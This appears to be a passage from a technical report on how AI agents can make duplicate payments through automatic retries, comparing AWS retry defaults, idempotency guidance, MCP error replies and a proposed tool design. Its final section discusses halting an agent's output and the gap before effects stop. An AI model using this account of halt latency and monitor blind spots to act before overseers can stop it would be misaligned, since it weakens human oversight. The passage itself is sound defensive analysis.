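Individual companies can measure their rates of duplicate and omitted payments, which can't be calculated from news reports. They can compare the bank's records with the payments they intended, then divide the number of duplicates and the number of omissions each by the number of invoices.

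A system that uses idempotency keys can also count how often the service detects a repeated request. If it detects 40 in 10,000 payments, roughly 0.4% of payments would have been at risk of duplication without the key. The count misses any repeat that arrives with a new key, so the company still needs to check the bank's records.

### What the documentation promises

AWS's software libraries retry failed requests by default. According to AWS's documentation, its Python library makes at most three attempts per request, with backoff, jitter and a quota that stops further attempts when retries keep failing. The library never retries an error that shows a problem with the request itself, such as a missing permission.

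AWS's *Retry behavior* lists network timeouts, which can leave it unclear whether a request succeeded, among the temporary errors that standard mode retries after shorter delays. Unless the developer turns these retries off, a tool built on a library that retries this way may repeat a write without notifying the model, as the harness did in Li's test of automatic retries.

AWS also offers an adaptive mode that adjusts its delays to the load and stops retrying when many calls fail, according to *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x*. This mode assumes that the program uses a single resource, such as one database table, so it may work poorly for an agent with many different tools.

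For agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* warns that retries without idempotency can duplicate side effects. It recommends computing each idempotency key from the workflow ID, task type and request content. An orchestrator that delegates a task should pass on its own key or one derived from it, which would put the invoice example in the bottom row of the table of 27 requests.

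Like other keys computed from a request's content, this recipe's key changes when a payment note is reworded and stays the same for a deliberate second payment. The key in Foojay's article also includes an identifier for each planned run of a step, which stays the same through every retry, so a deliberate second payment gets its own key. That key still depends on the arguments, so rewording the note still changes it.

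AWS also recommends looking up the key in a store of earlier results before acting. If the store holds a successful result, the agent returns it instead of repeating the operation. If the agent crashes after the payment but before saving the result, the store has nothing to return. Preventing a second payment then depends on another AWS recommendation, to send the same key to the outside service if it supports keys.

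AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* gives similar advice on checkpoints and tells developers to make every step idempotent before adding them. AWS Step Functions, which runs workflows, saves their state at every transition and can restart them from the point of failure. The saved state shows which step was under way, but not whether an outside system, such as a bank, had acted on it.

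*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes the widely adopted Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for finding and calling tools that leaves each tool's behaviour to whoever builds it. When a call fails, the reply carries an error flag and a text message, with no structured guidance on how to recover. A message such as "Payment failed" could mean that the bank refused the request or that the tool stopped waiting for an answer. Pan and Hou note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers how agents coordinate with one another and also doesn't prescribe how they use tools.

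Their own design puts more of the contract into the tool. Each tool's description states whether the tool reads data, writes data or does something irreversible, and lists the fields that identify an operation. Tools that write data enforce idempotency with a key from the caller. They can preview a change, make it, then reread the affected data to check whether the result matches the request.

Pan and Hou applied this design to 85 tools in a commercial system, but they provide little evidence about lost replies. The check after the action can't detect a write that commits later. The protocol also guarantees that no task gets permanently stuck, because an error always leads back to a state from which the tool can retry. That works well when an agent has named the wrong shop. After a payment with an unknown outcome, though, the right decision may be to stop, and the protocol has no final state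 for a write that someone has halted before its outcome is known.

The documents mix guarantees that software enforces with advice that a developer has to follow:

| Promise | What enforces it | What it leaves open when a payment goes quiet |
|---|---|---|
| At most three attempts per request by default (AWS's Python library) | The library | Whether one of the earlier attempts paid |
| No retry after a permission or validation error (the same library) | The library | Timeouts, which are the ambiguous case |
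| Saved state at every transition (Step Functions) | The service | Whether the interrupted step took effect |
| Stable keys, passed on to subagents (AWS's agent guidance) | Nothing, since this is advice | Everything, if the developer doesn't follow it |
| An error flag and a message (MCP, as Pan and Hou describe it) | The format of the reply | Whether the action took effect before the error |
| A key on every write (Pan and Hou's design) | The tool | Effects at an outside service that doesn't receive or enforce the key |

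None of these promises tells an orchestrator that a silent payment has failed. The strongest of them make it safe to ask again.

### Stopping the model and stopping its effects

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is short compared with the accounting agent's run, which lasted most of an hour. But at that agent's average rate, 35 seconds would still allow about 146 more calls, costing nearly $500.

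Stopping the output also doesn't recall requests that have already gone out. It is only the first step of a safe abort, and somebody still has to fence late requests and record the ones whose outcome is unknown.

A halt order also depends on a person or monitoring software noticing the problem. The accounting agent's error messages and rising costs could have triggered an alarm, but a redelivered payment produces no such warning.
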